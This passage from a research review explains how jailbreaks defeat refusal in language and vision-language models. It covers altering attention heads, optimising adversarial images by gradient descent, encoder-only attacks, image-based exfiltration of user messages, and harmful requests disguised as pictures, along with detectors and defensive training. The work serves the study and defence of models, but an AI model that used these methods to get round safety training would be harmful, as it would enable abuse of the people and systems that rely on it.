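| Zhou and colleagues | Effect of altering the head | Flattened attention in 1 to 5 heads | Success rate up 58 to 72 points on Llama-2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Effect of altering the head | Zeroed 1 to 5 heads | At most 3 points on Llama-2, but up to 45 with heads chosen for each request |
| Huang and colleagues | Component along the refusal direction | Masked outputs, with 50 heads in the example | Many more harmful answers |
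| Yin, Han and Li | Lower activity during successful attacks | Pushed 8 outputs against refusal | 95.0% success on Llama-3-8B |
| Srivastava and Panda | Attention to the system prompt | Zeroed up to 20 heads | At most one refusal lost |
| Srivastava and Panda | Layers with many high-scoring heads | Redirected attention with added tokens | 36%, 30% and 1% success |

The choice of heads probably explains much of the conflict. A head's attention to the system prompt does not show whether its output supports refusal. The system prompt also contains the first token of the input, the most common attention sink, so some high-scoring heads may only have been directing surplus attention there, and zeroing them would have little effect on refusal. Removing heads did weaken refusal when researchers chose them for their effect on a request or their contribution to the refusal direction.

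The kind of change also matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses when the component of its residual stream along the refusal direction exceeds 3, and that everything except one head contributes 4. The head contributes 2 if it attends only to safety-relevant text, −2 if only to other text, and −3 if only to text added by an attacker. If it divides its attention, it contributes the average of these values, weighted by how much attention each kind of text receives.

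| State of the head | Where it attends | Its contribution | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% safety-relevant, 20% other | 1.2 | 5.2 | Refusal |
| Zeroed | Irrelevant | 0 | 4.0 | Refusal |
| Flattened | 20% safety-relevant, 80% other | −1.2 | 2.8 | Compliance |
| Redirected | 10% safety-relevant, 10% other, 80% attack | −2.4 | 1.6 | Compliance |

Zeroing a head only removes its support for refusal, whereas the other changes can make it oppose refusal. Whether they do depends on the values. If other text contributed 0, the flattened head would still add 0.4 and the model would refuse. Yin, Han and Li also pushed heads against refusal instead of zeroing them. Their experiment shows that changing eight heads is enough to break refusal, but not that the model needs those heads to refuse.

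The system prompt may have contributed as well. Zhou and colleagues left it out, so their models' refusals depended on training alone. Srivastava and Panda's models also had explicit instructions to refuse, which may have compensated for missing heads. Arditi and colleagues similarly found that removing the refusal direction from Llama-2 was much less effective when the model had its default system message.

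Different judges are a less likely explanation. Huang and colleagues used the guard model Llama Guard 3, while Zhou and colleagues and Srivastava and Panda used keyword matching. Keyword judges tend to count too many successes, so they can't easily explain why zeroing produced so few. They could have inflated the 36% and 30% success rates for redirected attention. Srivastava and Panda argue that keyword matching cannot raise the success rate, but it did in Nguyen and colleagues' test of translated requests. Zhou and colleagues reduced overcounting by rejecting very short and repetitive answers.

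The studies also disagree about where the important heads are. Huang and colleagues found them mainly in the middle and upper layers, and note that Zhou and colleagues instead found early heads. Both can be right, because measuring a head's output along the refusal direction favours heads that write to it directly, while altering a head and measuring the effect on the final output can also reveal early heads that supply information to later ones. Yin, Han and Li traced the refusal direction backwards and analysed only the layers up to the one they took it from, so they could not have found important heads in later layers.

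A decisive experiment would use a single model, such as Llama-3-8B, which appears in three of the four studies. Researchers would rank its heads by attention to the system prompt and, separately, by contribution to refusal. They would then zero or redirect the same number of top heads from each list, with random heads as a control. Redirection should change attention weights inside the model rather than add tokens, which can have other effects. Each test should run with and without a system prompt, and a judge should score the answers on a graded scale.

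If zeroing the heads that contribute most to refusal left it intact but redirecting them broke it, that would support Srivastava and Panda's explanation. If zeroing them also broke refusal, Srivastava and Panda probably got their result because they removed the wrong heads. Huang and colleagues' results suggest the second explanation, although their main example removed 50 heads instead of 20.

### Signals of harm during a successful attack

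Yin, Han and Li also found that parts of a model can still detect harm while the model answers a harmful request. They began with about 10,000 attack prompts from several methods, including GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to jailbreak another. They paired each attack prompt with the plain request behind it and kept the pair only if the model refused the plain request and complied with the attack. This left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B, so the findings come from the small minority of attacks that worked.

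During these attacks, 19 heads in Llama-2 and 17 in Llama-3, mostly in the middle layers, became more active along their refusal-related directions. Another 43 heads in Llama-2 and 80 in Llama-3 responded to harmful requests in much the same way with or without an attack.

The overall signal still weakened during attacks. Average activity in the middle and later layers examined was 44% lower than for plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 28% lower in Llama-3. Suppressing the heads that had become more active reduced the remaining signal by only another 18% and 14%, respectively, so other parts of the model must supply most of it.

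The researchers measured the contributions of the request's tokens and the text added by the attack separately to find out where the changes came from. The request contributed similar amounts to suppressed and strengthened heads. The attack text's median contribution was about −1.5 standard deviations in the suppressed heads and +1.5 in the strengthened ones.

The negative contribution in the suppressed heads fits better with hijacking than with crowding out. In hijacking, a suffix dominates what the model writes at the last template tokens. If attack text only crowded out the request, it would reduce the request's contribution but add nothing against refusal. Crowding out may still play a part. The sample mixes suffixes with other attacks, so the median may not describe suffixes in particular.

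The positive contribution in the strengthened heads makes their role less clear. If much of their activity comes from the attack text, they may partly respond to strange or manipulative wording rather than to the harm in the request. Adding the same text to harmless requests would help show which of the two they respond to.

Yin, Han and Li used the remaining signals to build a detector that measures the model's internal activity at the end of the user's message, before the model answers. It averages the strongest readings from parts of the model that distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and flags the message if the average exceeds a threshold. The detector isn't limited to the strengthened heads. It doesn't require retraining the model, but the researchers used labelled examples to choose its settings for each model.

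They tested the detector on ten datasets and calculated macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless inputs. With Llama-3-8B, the detector's weighted average was 0.888, compared with 0.797 for the model's own refusals and 0.880 for the guard model WildGuard. With Llama-2-7B, the detector's average was 0.752. One large dataset accounted for about 39% of the weight in these averages. On a set that included GCG and AutoDAN attacks, the Llama-2 detector scored 0.797, below the 0.832 for the model's own refusals.

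False alarms were common on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The Llama-3 detector flagged 58% of these requests, although the model itself refused 67%. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity.

### Training more heads to support refusal

If refusal depends on a few heads, an attack only needs to affect those heads. Huang and colleagues found that several jailbreaks reduced the combined contribution of the eight heads that mattered most for each request, though different attacks weakened different heads. They therefore trained models to spread refusal across more heads.

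Their method adapts dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. The researchers trained each model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off half of its attention heads. Because the active heads kept changing, the model could not rely on any particular few. They used no dropout on harmless examples, which helped preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

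After this training, masking the most important heads increased harmful answers much more slowly, and the models resisted existing jailbreaks far better. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after training, as judged by Llama Guard 3. AutoDAN-HGA and SI-GCG are variants of AutoDAN and GCG, and Adaptive uses random search guided by the model's output probabilities.

| Model | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
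|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen-7B | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

The largest loss on seven tests of general ability was 2.5 points. Refusals of difficult but harmless requests changed by less than 2.5 points in either direction, so the models had not simply begun to refuse everything. However, the table compares the trained models with the originals, not with models that received the same extra examples without dropout, so some of the improvement may come from the examples alone.

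It is also unclear how much the heads themselves need to change. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a safety-trained model's attention weights with those from its pretrained version, the model remained almost as safe. Much of what safety heads do may therefore come from pretraining, with safety training teaching other parts of the model to use their output. Dropout might work by making those parts use more heads.

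### Heads that work against refusal

Some heads make refusal less likely. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a form of prefilling in which the model's answer already begins with agreement. They looked for heads that influenced whether Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B continued the answer or refused.

On one set of requests, the attack succeeded against Llama-2 in 16% of cases. Zeroing three safety heads raised this to 34%, while zeroing three heads that favoured continuing the text lowered it to 11%. Zeroing random heads made almost no difference. Removing a few heads may therefore matter more when an attack has already weakened refusal, which Srivastava and Panda did not test in their zeroing experiment. The judge applied fixed rules to answers of at most 32 tokens, so it could miss later refusals.

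Deng and colleagues also asked the models whether each request was harmful. Zeroing the safety heads in Llama-2 cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%. Zeroing them in Qwen2.5 left the share at 97.1%, but strongly amplifying them made the model answer "no" more often. They conclude that these heads mainly recognise harm in Llama-2 and carry out refusals in Qwen2.5. The evidence for Qwen2.5 is weaker, since strong amplification could also disrupt the model's judgement.

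Reasoning models may detect harm while they reason but lose the tendency to refuse just before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's internal vectors and applied it throughout the reasoning. In several poorly protected models, the predicted probability of refusal rose and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the template tokens that close the reasoning. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

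The classifier may have learned to recognise harmful subjects rather than an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations. In that case, the high readings would show that the model still represents the request as harmful, much like the persistent signals in Yin, Han and Li's study.

Yin, Leong and colleagues traced the drop to a small group of heads, mostly in deeper layers, whose outputs lowered the predicted probability of refusal. Removing 3% of a model's heads, chosen from this group, brought the attack success rate below 10%. Two of the models had originally given harmful answers to 31% and 32% of requests on one test. The researchers warn that removing heads can harm other abilities and that the remaining network may partly compensate for the loss.

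They therefore used the drop to choose examples for further safety training, selecting the 700 with the largest drops from a collection of about 40,000. After training on these alone, the two models gave harmful answers to 5% and 3% of requests on the same test. Training on the full collection reduced the rates to 2.5% and 1%, but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by 2.0 and 2.5 points, compared with 1.0 and 0.7 for the 700 examples.

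## Adversarial images and the search in pixels

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Its attention heads process vectors from both the picture and the text, so an attacker can try to weaken refusal through either. Pictures are often easier to use because gradients can guide changes to them directly, while for text gradients only help the attacker shortlist token swaps.

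### From a picture to a row of vectors

Most open vision-language models combine three parts. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) calls them the encoder, the interface and the language model. The encoder turns the picture into vectors. The interface is usually a projector, a small network that converts these vectors to the width of the language model's embeddings. Developers usually start with an existing encoder and language model. The open model LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

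Suppose the encoder receives a colour picture of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives 24 rows of 24 squares, or 576 patches, each with 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each). The encoder is usually a transformer too, so each of the 576 vectors it produces can also carry information from the rest of the picture. If these vectors have 1,024 entries and the language model's embeddings have 4,096, the projector converts one length to the other. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, write the whole process as

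$$H_{\text{image}} = W\,E(x), \qquad y = f\big([H_{\text{image}},\, H_{\text{text}}]\big)$$

where $x$ is the picture, $E$ the encoder, $W$ the projector, $f$ the language model and $y$ its answer. The square brackets mean that the image vectors and the text embeddings form a single sequence. The image positions therefore enter the same softmax as the system message and the request, and the template tokens before the answer can attend to them.

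Designs vary. LLaVA's original projector is a single matrix, while the projector in MiniGPT-4, another open model, condenses the whole picture into 32 vectors. LLaMA-Adapter instead feeds visual information into the language model's inner layers.

### Why pixels are easier to search than words

Each colour value in a picture has 256 levels, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. The gradient is usually accurate enough over such small steps to use directly, without the many test runs that GCG needs in each round.

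The projector can also pass the language model vectors that don't match any word, because they lie between token embeddings or far from all of them. Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack used such vectors, but users of a text-only service can't insert them. Uploading an image lets an attacker insert only the ones that the encoder and projector can produce.

Tiny changes can also add up. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss for colour value $i$, and the attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ levels in the helpful direction, the estimated fall in the loss is

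$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

A 336 by 336 colour picture has 338,688 values. If the average gradient is only 0.000002 per level and $\varepsilon$ is 8, the estimated fall in loss is about 5.4, enough to raise the probability of the attacker's chosen opening from 0.25% to 56%. The loss doesn't change linearly over such a distance, so attackers take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

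### Counting the possible inputs

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold $20 \times \log_2 32{,}000$, or about 300 bits. Each value in the picture can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, which gives it 17 options, so all the values together can hold $338{,}688 \times \log_2 17$, or about 1.4 million bits. The total is slightly lower for pictures with very dark or very bright spots, where some values can't change by the full 8 levels.

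*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison without limiting how much the pixels can change. A 224 by 224 pixel image takes up 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4. There are about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible images of that size, compared with $10^{128}$ possible texts of 32 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary.

These numbers don't prove that a model is vulnerable, because the risk depends on how much of the variation in pixels gets through the encoder and whether any of the resulting vectors make the language model comply. If a system passed on only the picture's average colour, rounded to whole levels, the attacker could still choose among 1.4 million bits' worth of pictures, but those pictures would produce at most $17^3 = 4{,}913$ different averages, or about 12 bits. Capacity isn't the main obstacle for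 text attacks either, since GCG often finds a working suffix within those 300 bits.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for an adversarial picture is projected gradient descent, which shares the abbreviation PGD with Geisler and colleagues' text attack. Each step changes the picture $x_t$ to

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t))\big)$$

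Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, often the same token-forcing loss as in GCG, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. The projection $\Pi$ then replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one. Permitted values lie between 0 and 255 and differ from the original values by at most the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

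For example, if a pixel's red value was originally 120 and the budget is 8 levels, the value must stay between 112 and 128. After some steps it has reached 127, and its gradient is −0.0003, so more red would lower the loss. With a step size of 2, the value rises to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. If the gradient had been positive, the value would have fallen to 125.

Papers usually write a budget of 8 levels as 8/255. Bailey, Ong and colleagues point out in *Image Hijacks* (2023) that a small budget matters when an attacker wants somebody else to pass on a harmless-looking picture. People who want to jailbreak a model for their own use don't need to hide the changes, so their budget can be unlimited.

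### Weak text searches and strong image searches

In early comparisons, images looked far more dangerous than text. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tried to make text models produce toxic phrases in otherwise harmless conversations. They used two search methods, GBDA and ARCA, which could change up to 30 tokens. On Vicuna, the success rate was between 0% and 8%, depending on the method and on whether the added tokens came before or after the question.

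The attacks may have failed on Vicuna because it was robust or because the searches were poor. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test problems with known solutions. For each problem, they ran the older model GPT-2 on up to a million token sequences to find ones that made it produce an unlikely next token. They then tested whether each method could find any sequence with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The methods' failures on Vicuna were therefore weak evidence that it was safe.

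The same researchers then optimised pictures on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, and made them produce the toxic phrase every time. An attack counted as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in the answer, and the conversations contained no harmful request. The 100% success rate therefore shows that the pictures can control what a model says, more than that they can stop it refusing. LLaVA needed the smallest changes to the pictures. The paper describes it as ten times as vulnerable as the others, but the average changes it reports for the other models are only about three to five times as large as LLaVA's.

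Carlini and colleagues suspected that a better search would also succeed with text alone. Zou and colleagues published GCG the following month. They ran different tests, but GCG's success on Vicuna supports the view that poor searches had made text look safer than it was.

### One picture for many requests

Qi and colleagues optimised a single picture to make MiniGPT-4 likely to produce any of 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race or humanity in general. None of the sentences contained instructions for crimes. The researchers then placed the picture before 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each and judged them by hand. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

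| Input | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Changes of up to 16 levels | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Changes of up to 32 levels | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Unlimited changes | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text, 32 tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

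The picture made the model more willing to help with violence, although none of the 66 sentences contained such a request. Qi and colleagues compare the attack to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by optimising its input and leaving its weights unchanged. On this view, the sentences are examples of a general harmful style, and the picture makes the model respond in that style. Refusal also varies largely along one direction in the internal vectors of many chat models, which might explain why a picture optimised for insults affects other requests. But Qi and colleagues did not examine the model's internal vectors.

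MiniGPT-4 was an easy target because half of its answers to the requests about violence and crime were harmful even with an ordinary picture. Qi and colleagues also tested a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which had stronger safety training. On 1,225 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, the attack raised the share of toxic answers from 9.2% to 52.3%, so it does not depend on weak safety training alone.

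The text attack used 12 times as much computation as the image attack and still did worse overall. However, it used AutoPrompt's search, which is much weaker than GCG. Qi and colleagues warn that nothing in theory guarantees an advantage for images and that better text searches might narrow the gap.

### When the text search improves

Bailey and colleagues used GCG for their comparison, and the gap narrowed. They also attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, with three goals. The first was to jailbreak the model, and they judged the results by hand on 100 held-out requests. The second was to make the model answer every request with the same fixed sentence. The third was to make it copy the user's message into a command that would email the message to the attacker.

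| Attack | Jailbreak | Fixed sentence | Leaked message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes of up to 2 levels | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes of up to 4 levels | 76% | 94% | 80% |
| Changes of up to 8 levels | 92% | 99% | 73% |
| Changes of up to 32 levels | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| Unlimited changes | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG, 32 tokens of text | 82% | 13.5% | 0% |

For jailbreaks, the best images succeeded on only ten more requests out of 100 than GCG, and images with a budget of 4 levels did slightly worse than GCG. Images had a much larger advantage when the output had to be exact. A jailbreak mainly has to change how the answer begins, whereas the other two goals require control over every token. With GCG, the model often produced the fixed sentence but added wrong tokens after it, which counted as a failure.

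The jailbreak rate was lower with unlimited changes, even though a larger budget includes every picture that a smaller one allows. Bailey and colleagues think the search overfitted to the forced opening, so that the model reproduced the opening without answering the request. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in the token-forcing loss in text attacks.

Vision training may also have made the model easier to attack. LLaVA's developers retrained the language model when they connected it to the encoder, and Bailey and colleagues suspect that this undid some of its safety training and so helped 4% of requests succeed with an unaltered picture. Retraining can't fully explain the weakness to images, because MiniGPT-4's developers left its language model unchanged.

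A single adversarial picture can also work for many requests on other models. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) used one synthetic picture with a range of harmful prompts and achieved success rates of up to 93% on some models.

### Attacking only the encoder

All these image attacks compute gradients through the whole model, so the attacker needs the language model's weights. Shayegani and colleagues used only the encoder, so their attack needs only a form of grey-box access. Many developers build on public encoders such as CLIP, so an attacker may have the encoder even when the company keeps the language model private.

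Without the language model, the attacker can't compute the probability of a compliant answer. Shayegani and colleagues instead chose a harmful target picture and searched for a harmless-looking one with nearly the same encoding:

$$\min_x \; \lVert E(x) - E(x_{\text{target}}) \rVert_2$$

The attack pairs the resulting picture with a vague question, itself harmless, about whatever the picture shows. The language model receives only the encoder's output for the picture, so it processes the disguised picture much as it would the target. The attack relies on the model refusing less often when the harmful subject comes from a picture than when it comes from text.

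Three people judged the answers across eight categories of harm without seeing the inputs. The attack succeeded in 87% of attempts on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2 when its targets combined an object and written words. The lower rate may not mean that LLaMA-Adapter V2 is safer, because it is also worse at interpreting images.

CLIP also has a text encoder, so the researchers tried to match the picture's vector to the vector of a harmful phrase. This succeeded in under 1% of attempts on both models. CLIP places pictures and texts in separate regions of its vector space even when they have the same meaning, a separation known as the modality gap. Shayegani and colleagues suggest that a picture pushed towards the text region no longer resembles anything the model saw in training. Bailey and colleagues also failed to match pictures to text vectors in informal tests. The whole-model attack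 avoids this problem because it optimises for the desired answer, regardless of where the picture's vectors lie.

Encoder attacks also need less computation. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) examined four open models in which the encoder has between 1.6% and 18% of the weights. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an encoder attack took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The encoder stays the same size when developers attach it to a larger language model, so it has only 0.9% of the weights in the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen.

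Zini and colleagues tested image descriptions rather than jailbreaks. They asked each model to describe the altered picture in one sentence, then used a small language model to compare the answer with a description of the original or of a target picture. The table shows results when each pixel value could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the usual 256 levels.

| Model | Any wrong description | Description of the chosen target |
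|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Disrupting the encoding was easy on every model, but steering it to a chosen target was much harder. The researchers paired source and target pictures at random, so an attack might have to make the encoder represent a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Quadrupling the budget raised the targeted success rate on Qwen to 25.0% but left Phi's at 1.6%. The differences between models suggest that some encoders are much harder to steer, though a short search with one method can't show that Phi's encoder is secure.

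The targeted rates are also far below the success rates in *Jailbreak in pieces*. Shayegani and colleagues attacked older models and let the search continue until the two encodings nearly matched, while Zini and colleagues limited the number of steps and the change to each pixel. An encoder attack that hides a harmful picture works only if the model encodes the adversarial image much as it would encode that picture, so the difficulty of steering the encoding should limit how often the jailbreak succeeds.

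### Pictures as discrete tokens

Some models convert pictures into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Chameleon and the later model Emu3 both work this way, and a single transformer processes the picture tokens and text tokens together. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, describe how an image tokenizer works. It first computes ordinary vectors $h_i$ and then replaces each one with the nearest entry in a learned codebook:

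$$q_i = \arg\min_k \lVert h_i - e_k \rVert_2$$

where $e_k$ is entry $k$ of the codebook and $q_i$ is the number of the chosen entry.

This step hinders attacks that rely on gradients. Suppose each vector is a single number and the codebook contains only 0 and 1. The values 0.3 and 0.4 both become 0, so moving between them doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero. The output jumps to 1 just past 0.5, but the attacker can't learn from the gradient at 0.3 that the jump exists or that it would help.

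In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) got around this on Chameleon-7B by training a small network to imitate the tokenizer's replacement step smoothly, then computing gradients through that network. One version of the network predicted embeddings and the other a mixture of tokens. They optimised a picture for each of 80 harmful requests, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. Without an attack, the model gave harmful answers to 2.5% of the requests.

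| Attack | Success with the stand-in in place | Success with the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, stand-in predicts embeddings | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Picture, stand-in predicts tokens | 71.3% | 47.5% |

GCG succeeded on 63.8% of the requests. The paper's conclusion that pictures outperform text holds only if the attacker replaces part of the model with the stand-in. Anyone who can do that already controls the model and could insert vectors directly. With the real tokenizer, which an ordinary user would face, the best picture attack did worse than GCG. It was also fragile, since other values of one smoothing setting gave success rates between 0% and 36% with the same tokenizer.

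The picture attack used about a third of the computation GCG needed, by the researchers' estimate, although it optimised 1,024 image tokens instead of 20 text tokens. It succeeded on about 70% of requests when the target opening restated the request, but on less than 20% when the target was a single word of agreement. Zou and colleagues had noticed the same problem in text attacks.

Rando and colleagues also built single pictures to work with many requests. A picture optimised on ten requests worked for 72.5% of the 80 others, compared with 50.0% for a GCG string built the same way. But the picture was made using the stand-in that predicts embeddings, and pictures made that way had failed completely with the real tokenizer, so the higher rate probably depends on the stand-in too.

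Bhagwatkar and colleagues studied a wider range of tokenizers. One of their attacks ignores the codebook and pushes the vectors $h_i$ as far as possible from their original values, so that they may end up near different entries. Another attack covers the whole model. It computes the answer with the real replacement step but computes the gradient as if that step left the vectors unchanged.

A whole-model attack on a multimodal model built from Llama-2-7B and the UniTok tokenizer cut its average accuracy on three sets of questions about pictures from 66.9% to 10.0% with pixel changes of up to 2 levels, and to 6.4% with changes of up to 4. The tokenizer's discrete step therefore gave this model little protection against wrong answers.

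But changing the tokens isn't enough for a successful attack. In a test of two other models, failed attacks still changed an average of 125 or 126 of the 128 image tokens. Many codebook entries probably have similar meanings, so a model can receive almost entirely different tokens and still recognise the picture. This is one reason Bhagwatkar and colleagues measure the distance between vectors instead of counting changed tokens.

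### Wrong descriptions and harmful answers

Many results on adversarial images concern whether a model identifies an image correctly, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Zini and colleagues made Granite-Vision describe a tank as an ambulance. This could be dangerous in a system that relies on the description, but it isn't a jailbreak, because nobody asked for anything harmful. A model that misidentifies every picture might still refuse every harmful request, and a picture can break refusal even if the model would describe it correctly.

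Bhagwatkar and colleagues' forced captions fall between the two. Small changes to a photograph made the UniTok model caption it with an insult or a request to transfer money. The attacker chose this harmful language word for word. However, the researchers showed only a few examples, gave no success rate, and did not test whether the model would answer requests it normally refuses.

The two kinds of test also allow different amounts of change to the image. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) limits the change to each pixel when it attacks captions but sets no limit for jailbreaks. It optimises the jailbreak pictures towards harmful sentences in 12 languages, pairs the pictures with prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and uses the guard model Llama Guard 4 to judge the answers. A caption attack that works with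 changes of at most 4 levels therefore can't be compared directly with a jailbreak that has no such limit. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) belongs with the caption attacks. It reports that changes of at most 4 levels can replace what a model perceives with something the attacker chose.

Evidence on jailbreaks is older than evidence on wrong descriptions. Qi, Bailey, Rando and their colleagues optimised their pictures on models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 13 billion weights. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Kimi-VL and the reasoning model GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. They attribute part of the poor transfer of earlier pictures to the token-forcing loss, which requires one exact wording when many others would serve the attacker. Their own loss rewards answers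 with a similar meaning. They also tried their pictures on three small, inexpensive hosted models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

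## Harmful requests carried by pictures, speech and video

A picture can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request even if nobody has optimised its pixels. For example, a user can replace the name of a dangerous object in a question with a photograph of the object. The written question then contains no harmful words, and some models answer it although they refuse the all-text version. The user doesn't need gradients or access to the model's weights.

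*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with 972 harmful requests, each in a text-only version and a version with text and an image. The table shows how often six models refused.

| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
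| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

Two language models compared the versions and classified at least 97% of the harmful pairs as having the same intent, so the picture versions were not simply vaguer.

### Refusal that follows the text

One likely cause is that developers have done most of their safety training on text. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 2 to 32 billion weights, combining 472 harmful intents with eight image conditions and three kinds of written query. When the query itself was harmful, the image usually made little difference, and five of the models refused more than 90% of requests in every condition.

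The image mattered much more when a neutral query asked about the activity it showed. The ten models refused 10.4% to 93.4% of these queries when the image showed a harmful scene, and 61.7% to 100% when it contained the harmful request as text. Every model refused the text version more often. A scene can be less specific than a sentence, which may explain part of the difference, but the models also seem to recognise harm more readily in words, even when the words are inside an image.

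Li and colleagues then looked for individual neurons, single values computed inside a layer, that supported refusal. For harmful text, they found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Setting these neurons to their average values on harmless requests lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and altering them had no consistent effect. In a separate analysis, about five directions in the internal vectors captured safety for text, while pictures required at least 50.

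Four of the ten models were trained on text and images together from the start and showed the same pattern, so attaching a vision encoder to a finished language model can't be the only cause.

### Measuring the shift away from refusal

A model might also have a working refusal mechanism that pictures fail to trigger. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared requests that included a picture with versions that replaced the picture with a written caption. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. In the middle layers, it separated harmful from harmless text with about 90% accuracy. On the picture versions, its accuracy fell to about 60%, and it labelled roughly 70% of the harmful requests safe. The pictures had moved the vectors towards the region for harmless text,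 and attacks succeeded more often on sets of requests whose vectors had moved further that way.

*MMAligner* goes further by estimating the point at which a model starts to refuse. The researchers computed a refusal direction $\hat{d}$ from text-only requests. The position of an input $x$ along it is

$$s(x) = (e(x) - \mu_{\text{safe}}) \cdot \hat{d}$$

where $e(x)$ is the vector at the last input token in a chosen layer and $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ is the average for harmless inputs. They then pushed 20 harmless inputs along $\hat{d}$ until the model refused each one, and took the median distance as the refusal threshold $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 10, a written request at 14 should trigger a refusal, while a picture version at 6 should not, even if the model understands both.

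For Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of the harmful text requests lay beyond the threshold, compared with 42.6% of the picture versions. Between text and pictures, the share fell from 89.0% to 51.9% for the Llama model and from about 32% to almost nothing for the two LLaVA models.

To test whether the refusal mechanism still worked, the researchers pushed 50 harmless picture requests along $\hat{d}$ by the threshold distance. The four models then refused 68% to 92% of them, compared with 0% to 18% after pushes of the same size in the opposite or an unrelated direction. Refusal learned from text can therefore still operate when a picture is present. The measured shift is less certain because the researchers estimated separate thresholds for text and picture inputs, and a higher threshold for pictures could explain some of the drop.

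*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also found that refusal directions extracted from text work on images. However, a component common to all images made safe and unsafe ones score strongly towards refusal, so the researchers had to subtract it before they could use the direction to distinguish them. Evidently, images don't move every model's vectors towards the harmless side.

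### Blank images and refusal

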